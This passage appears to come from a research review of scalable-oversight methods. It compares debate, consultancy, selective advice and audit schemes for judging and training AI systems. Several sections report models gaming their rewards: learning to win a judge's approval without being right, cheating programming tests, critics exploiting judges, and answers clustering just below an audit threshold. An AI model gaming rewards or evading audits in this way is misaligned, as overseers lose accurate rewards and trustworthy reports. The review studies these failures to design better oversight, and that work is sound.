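Two other groups read a debate, answered again, and then discussed the question, one group with other people and the other with two language models. Their answers before the discussion give more evidence about debate itself. The flip counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

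| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 right verdicts | 19 of 54 wrong verdicts |
| Debate, before talking to people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 of 66 | 21 of 61 |
| Debate, before talking to AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 of 53 | 18 of 52 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

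Carro and colleagues emphasise the first row, the only one with a significant gain (p = .028). That group happened to start about ten points lower than the others, which left it more room to improve. Random second answers can't explain much of its gain, because they would have overturned more than four right verdicts. The three debate groups together give a more cautious estimate. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten points, compared with sixteen for the first group.

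Consultancy overturned right and wrong verdicts at similar rates (44% and 41%), while raising participants' average confidence from 57 to 73. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68 in the first group. Final accuracy was only nine points higher after debate alone than after consultancy, a gap that chance could produce in groups of this size, so the direct comparison is weaker evidence of a difference between the protocols than these patterns suggest.

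In the pooled results, debate corrected 35% of wrong verdicts and overturned 16% of right ones. If those rates were the same at every level of confidence, debate would raise accuracy for judges whose chance of being right alone was below about 69% and lower it for judges above that. The same calculation gives a threshold of 48% for consultancy. Guessing on a question with two answers is right 50% of the time, so these results give no reason to use consultancy at any level of confidence.

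A threshold on confidence would work only if people's confidence reflected their chance of being right. To examine this, Carro and colleagues split a pooled sample of debate and deliberation participants into less and more confident halves, then split it again at confidence levels of 50 and 70. The less confident people gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more than the more confident people, but no difference was significant (all p > .15).

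Even if the difference is real, the more confident people still gained from debate. The average gain was about ten points or more and the difference was under five, so they gained at least five points. Debating every case would therefore have been more accurate than skipping theirs. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, participants with high confidence gained almost nothing from debate, but they didn't lose accuracy on average. In both experiments, then, the only reason to withhold debate from confident people would be to save time.

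That conclusion applies to questions on which confident people are often wrong. Carro and colleagues wanted questions that people would get wrong about half the time, and their false statements follow from plausible misconceptions. Such a sample is unlikely to show how often debate makes correct verdicts wrong on questions that people reliably answer correctly. The closest evidence comes from the 47 people in the debate-only group who held a true general belief about the technology, which made the specific question easier. Their accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

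Confidence was more informative after the debate. In the pooled sample, 61.3% of all final verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those held with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those at 85 or more. Only 27.6% of verdicts reached 85, and the rest were right about 56% of the time. Confidence measured after the debate comes too late for routing, but an overseer could use it to choose which verdicts to check further, bearing in mind that a quarter of the most confident ones were wrong.

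Collecting more verdicts is another way to use people's time. When Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, 62.5% of the groups were right. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. After discussing the debate with other people, participants were more confident but no more accurate than they had been straight after reading it.

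### Advice that appears only when it is likely to help

A system can also use a person's first answer to determine when they need help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online workers, who each estimated the chance that each of 50 criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Every participant made a first estimate alone. In some conditions, they might then see an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.

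To decide when to show the advice, Noti and Chen trained a model on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment. Each example included the case, the person's estimate, the algorithm's estimate, and a label for whether the algorithm had been closer to what the defendant did. The model therefore learned to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person. This is closer to the escalation rule than a measure of the person's uncertainty would be.

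The experiment compared this learned policy with four others. In one, perfectly timed advice appeared exactly when the algorithm's estimate was closer to the outcome than the person's. Nobody could arrange this in practice, so that condition is an upper limit, like an oracle router. If a person estimates a 30% risk and the defendant keeps to the terms, the error is 0.3, so the linear score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 and the quadratic score is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The last column shows how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it.

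| When advice appeared | Quadratic score | Linear score | Influence of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 | 0.32 |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.578 | 0.77 |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 0.622 | 0.81 |
| Perfectly timed | 0.825 | 0.653 | 0.79 |

The learned policy showed advice on 37% of estimates and was right about whether to show it 74% of the time. People did significantly better with it than with constant advice on both the quadratic score, where it achieved 20% of the possible improvement, and the linear score, where it achieved 59%. Showing advice at random times did no better than constant advice on either score, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases and not just from advising less often.

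Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. An estimate above 30% counted as high risk. People with selective advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they rated 51% of those who broke their terms as low risk, compared with 42% under constant advice, so whether selective advice is an improvement depends on which error does more harm.

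People gave advice far more weight when it was occasional, as the last column of the table shows. Within the random condition, those who happened to receive advice less often also followed it more closely, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. They warn that other differences between the conditions may have contributed to the gap between occasional and constant advice. If people respond to debates in the same way, a judge who rarely sees one may be easier to persuade, toward a right or wrong answer, than an experiment participant who sees one every time. Helpful and harmful flips might then both be more common with selective debate than the rates measured with constant debate suggest.

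Another drawback of constant advice was that people learned to imitate the algorithm. It never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero themselves, although their zero predictions had been more accurate than their predictions on average. People with selective advice kept predicting zero. A person who picks up an AI's habits is less useful as a check on it, because a second judge adds little when it repeats the first one's errors.

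These results concern a single number from an algorithm that was not designed to mislead anyone. A policy trained to predict when such an algorithm is more accurate might not predict when a debate with one dishonest side will help.

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) proposes a different rule for when to give advice. Its system makes a recommendation only if a model of the person predicts at least a 50% chance that they will accept it. This avoids wasting effort on advice the person would reject. However, someone who is confidently wrong may be the least likely to accept a correction, so this rule could withhold help where it is most needed.

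### How much automation leaves for people to do

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) takes an economic approach to fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements were true, and in some conditions they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. Let x be that estimate, and V(x) the share of statements people judge correctly when they see it. If the estimates are calibrated, following the AI gives an accuracy of max{x, 1 − x}, so the overseer should let the AI judge a statement alone whenever that exceeds V(x). For example, at x = 0.95, following the AI is right 95% of the time. If people who see that estimate are right only 88% of the time, involving them lowers accuracy by seven percentage points.

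This is the escalation rule with a person in place of the protocol. Agarwal and colleagues estimated V(x) in a first experiment and used it to predict the accuracy of five policies in a second. Their plan for the second experiment, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants to judge eight claims under each policy. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

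Under the best policy, the AI judged the statements it was confident about, and people judged the rest after seeing the AI's estimate. Hiding the estimate made no detectable difference, because an estimate near 50% gives people little information. Jain and colleagues likewise found that most summaries of an unsure AI's conclusions did not help. When people had to make every decision, however, showing them the estimate improved accuracy, because they then also saw the AI's confident estimates.

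Routing may help less as AI systems improve. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and recalculated the best policy. The new policy still sent a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and was only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. This calculation assumes that people would be as accurate as before on statements given the same AI probability. If the statements on which a better AI is still uncertain are also harder for people, routing would help even less. The 1.6 points that Jain and colleagues gained with a rater built on Gemini 1.5 Pro could therefore shrink with a current model.

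### Would people know when to ask for help?

None of these experiments let people decide whether to receive help. Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to select the cases, Noti and Chen used a learned policy to time the advice, and Carro and colleagues showed a protocol to everyone. So the evidence on whether people would ask for help at the right moments is indirect, and most of it is discouraging.

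In the fact-checking experiment, people gave too little weight to the AI's estimates, mainly because they overrated their own information. Someone who makes that mistake will probably also ask for help too rarely. Professional radiologists made a related error, so expertise in a subject evidently doesn't guarantee skill in using advice about it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. They did benefit from another kind of assistance, extra information about the patient.

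A person can both ignore a sound but unexplained number and accept a well-argued falsehood, so people's neglect of a bare probability is compatible with the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues observed. Their raters saw an AI's judgment together with reasoning or a confidence score, on sentences where the AI was often wrong, whereas the fact-checkers most clearly underused the AI when it was confident and usually right. Debate supplies arguments on both sides, so studies of bare predictions don't show which mistake judges of debates would make more often.

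A direct test would have people answer a question, state their confidence and say whether they want to see a debate. The researchers would then show the debate to a random half of those who asked for it and a random half of those who declined, and have everyone answer again. If people judge their need well, debate should clearly improve accuracy among those who asked but hardly improve it among those who declined. The researchers could also test whether requests for help predict the gain better than confidence ratings, and use the people who saw no debate to measure how many verdicts change on a second attempt anyway.

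## Does selective use still give good incentives when verdicts train a model?

When a judge scores a fixed set of answers, accepting its confident verdicts without debate or consultancy does limited damage, because the number of confident errors can't grow. In training, a developer uses the verdicts as rewards, and the model learns to produce more of whatever earns them. If no protocol examines confident verdicts, a wrong answer that looks obviously right earns full reward, so confident errors may become more common than they were before training.

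Suppose that on some hard questions 40% of a model's answers are right but look doubtful, 10% are wrong but convincing, and 50% are wrong and look doubtful. The judge accepts the convincing answers without debate and sends the rest to debate, which approves 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that approval is the reward, and that each round of training multiplies each kind of answer's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. Accuracy rises from 40% to 64% after three rounds, but falls back to 40% by the eighth, when convincing wrong answers make up the other 60%. If every answer went to debate, with the same approval rates, accuracy would reach 93% after three rounds and keep rising.

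The selective scheme fails in this example because the judge is less sure of the right answers than of the convincing wrong ones. If the judge were equally sure of both, both would earn full reward, and training would not favor the right ones. Judges already make more confident errors when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, as JEV did, so a model may easily find such answers.

### What a convincing wrong answer earns

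Suppose a convincing wrong answer earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if the protocol catches it, and the protocol catches 70% of those it examines. If the protocol examines every case, the expected reward is 0.30. If it examines a random 10% of confident cases, it catches only 7% of these answers, and the expected reward is 0.93.

A penalty F for being caught lowers the expected reward for a convincing wrong answer to 0.93 − 0.07F, which reaches zero only when F is about 13. Zero is the right target if the model can't find a right answer and would earn nothing by saying so. If it can find one, convincing wrong answers only have to earn less than right ones. Right answers earn 0.80 in the example above, so either a penalty of about 2 or checking 29% of confident cases with no penalty would be enough.

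Large penalties are hard to use in practice. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a small model against a flawed reward model and audited a random share of its answers with a more reliable one. They penalized answers that the flawed model had overrated, and made the penalty larger when audits were rarer, keeping the audit rate times the penalty constant. With 2% of answers audited, independent judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.6% without audits. With 20% audited and a penalty one-tenth as large, the figure was 71.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the rare, very large penalties, which let a few answers dominate each training step.

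Moderate penalties can fail too. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems with a test it had already learned to cheat, and used a reliable test for audits. They audited a third of the passing answers at random and penalised each cheat they caught. Cheats still made up 46 to 56% of answers at the end, compared with 53% without audits. When they kept the same penalty but audited the problems on which the fewest answers passed, cheating fell to almost nothing within about ten training steps. Their training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so an undetected cheat gains most when few of the others pass. The targeted audits also failed when they covered only 10% of passing answers.

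A developer can also enlarge the correction to make up for unchecked cases. Suppose an accepted answer earns a, a caught one should earn c, and audits cover a share r of cases. The caught answer then receives a + (c − a)/r. In the example, that is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9, which restores the expected reward of 0.30. On a second task, with 28% of passing answers audited, Li, Wang and colleagues found that this correction suppressed cheating, but accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with targeted audits.

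Random audits did better in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which used a different correction on a very small model and a simple task. Accuracy reached 95.2% when a quarter of accepted answers were audited and 97.2% when all of them were. In all three studies, the audits relied on a check the researchers treated as trustworthy. Debate misses some errors and rejects some correct answers, so penalties based on it would also fall on some correct answers.

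### What random checks reveal

Even when random checks are too rare to remove the incentive, they help an overseer estimate how many confident verdicts are wrong. Let x be the share of checked verdicts that the protocol overturns. With g and h as before (the shares of wrong and right verdicts it overturns), the share of confident errors is

e = (x − h)/(g − h).

Suppose g is 70% and h is 2%. If the protocol overturns 54 of 1,000 checked verdicts, about 5% of confident verdicts are wrong. If it overturns 88 of the next 1,000, that share has doubled to 10%. The increase is too large to put down to chance, but with only 100 verdicts checked each time, a rise from five overturned to nine could be chance.

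*IMMACULATE* (2026), which discusses auditing companies that sell access to language models, points out that the number of checks needed to find a problem doesn't grow with the workload. It depends on how common the problem is, how often a check detects it, and how sure the auditor wants to be. If 5% of confident verdicts are wrong and debate catches 70% of them, 85 random checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 1% are wrong, it takes 427 checks for the same chance.

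These calculations assume that g and h stay the same, but training can also teach a model to win debates when it is wrong. The protocol would then overturn fewer wrong verdicts, and the estimate could stay at 5% while the true share of errors rose. To detect this, an overseer needs to settle some of the checked cases by other means, such as a specialist's answer.

Another advantage of random audits over a threshold is that a model can't learn which answers will escape them. Wang and colleagues also tried auditing answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold. They found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The difference could be due to chance, and any evasion was slight, since the share of answers over the threshold rose from 5% to 8.2% during training. Per audit, random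 and threshold audits improved the model about equally.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to evaluate a protocol. They imagine a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. Because current models usually tell the truth, this judge would be very accurate, but a model would gain nothing by being honest.

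Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares what an AI earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for a false one:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. The two come from separate sessions, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A negative difference means that the AI gets more reward for arguing for the false answer.

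The measure can reverse a conclusion about easy cases. If a judge working alone gives the right answer a probability of 85%, direct answering rewards agreement with the judge, with a score difference of log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. If a consultant can raise the judge's probability for the answer it argues for to 95% when that answer is true and 75% when it is false, and consultants choose the true answer 95% of the time, the judge's average probability for the right answer rises to 91.5%. Consultancy appears to have improved these easy cases, but it has removed most of the reward for honesty, because the score difference has fallen to log(0.95/0.75), or 0.24.

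When both debaters speak at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever one is honest, so the score difference and the judge's own score are equivalent. Requiring that a protocol not worsen easy cases therefore protects incentives in these debates. In consultancy, however, the overseer has to test consultants arguing for the true answer as well as those arguing for a false one.

Selective invocation can also reward some lies even when the average score difference is good. If a judge is 95% sure on each of 100 easy-looking cases and right on 95, the difference is +2.94 on those 95 and −2.94 on the other five. The average is 2.65, but on those five a model scores far higher by agreeing with the judge than by telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work should also look at the worst cases.

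The researchers tested the measure on 100 school arithmetic problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using a version based on squared errors, with scores from −2 to 2. Direct answering scored 1.24, debate 1.37 to 1.42, and consultancy only 0.28 to 0.37. The test is small, its models are old, and the researchers had to instruct them to argue for wrong answers. A model in training would instead search for the wrong answers that score best, so a good result on this benchmark doesn't guarantee good incentives during training.

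### Training with a debate on every answer

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model could adapt during training, while the judge stayed fixed. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight independent judge votes that accepted its answer. In the debate version, a critic trained from the same model argued against the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them as rewards only in a third version, to show how much better training could go with a perfect judge.

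| Reward came from | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, a gain of two points. With the judge alone, rewards kept rising after accuracy peaked, but accuracy fell because the model was learning to win approval without being right. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. This matters more than the two-point gain because a developer who has no right answers can't tell when to stop training.

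The baseline also shows what could happen to cases that a selective scheme accepts without debate. As training went on, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A scheme that skipped debate whenever all eight votes approved would exempt from criticism exactly the solutions that earn the highest reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more readily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, so a model could pick up a bad habit on a few undebated cases and use it everywhere.

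Debate alone did not prevent exploitation, because the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited the length of critiques. They warn that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge in training unless developers restrict them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title, go further and expect a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward to find flaws in that source unless something in the training prevents it.

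The limits on critiques may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers rewarded critics for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critics improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge tended to stick with its first verdict. A confident judge might do so even more often, in which case the 70% catch rate in the earlier example would be too high.

### The case for leaving easy verdicts alone

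One reply is that a protocol that makes easy verdicts less accurate also makes the rewards based on them less accurate. In the earlier workload of 1,000 cases, debating the 700 on which the judge was confident overturned 49 of 665 right verdicts and 14 of 35 wrong ones. If those verdicts were approvals used as rewards, debate would take rewards away from three or four right answers for every wrong one.

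Even so, the debates improve the incentive. Without them, right and wrong answers in this group both earn 1, but with them right answers earn 0.93 on average and wrong ones 0.60. In general, right answers earn 1 − h and wrong ones 1 − g, so the rewards favour right answers whenever g is larger than h. When 95% of the verdicts are already right, debate raises accuracy only if g is more than 19 times h. A protocol can therefore fall far short of raising accuracy on easy cases and still reward right answers more than wrong ones.

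The reply is stronger when the mistakes follow a pattern. Random rejections of right answers tend to cancel out over many cases, though they slow learning and can reduce accuracy, as the enlarged correction of −9 may do. If critics can reliably persuade the judge to reject one kind of right answer, such as a short proof that omits routine steps, the model will learn to avoid it, and further training will strengthen the habit. However, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which solutions became more accurate even though the critic had learned to mislead the judge.

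A developer can also keep training rewards separate from the verdicts people rely on. After debate training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton would discard the critic and use only the model's first answer. The same judge could then use debate during training even on cases where it is confident, and answer such cases directly afterwards. Harmful flips would affect the model's rewards but not users' decisions.

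### No direct test yet

No published study appears to have trained a model using debate only on uncertain cases. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a debate should continue, but the reward comes from known answers, and the model learns to moderate debates rather than to write the answers under review.

The closest experiment is still the training run by Xu and colleagues, which used a stronger judge instead of debate. Escalating the most uncertain 6 to 7% of comparisons to that judge gave a win rate of 28.9%, while escalating a similar share at random gave 26.5%. This difference is again small enough to be chance.

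Their routing signal suits training in one respect, because it responds to unfamiliar cases. If the trained model starts writing in a strange new way to win approval, the scheme should escalate more of its answers, however strongly the reward model prefers them. The scheme gives less protection against wrong answers that look familiar. Xu and colleagues compared the finished models but did not track how often the reward model was confidently wrong during training, so their results can't show whether confident errors became more common.
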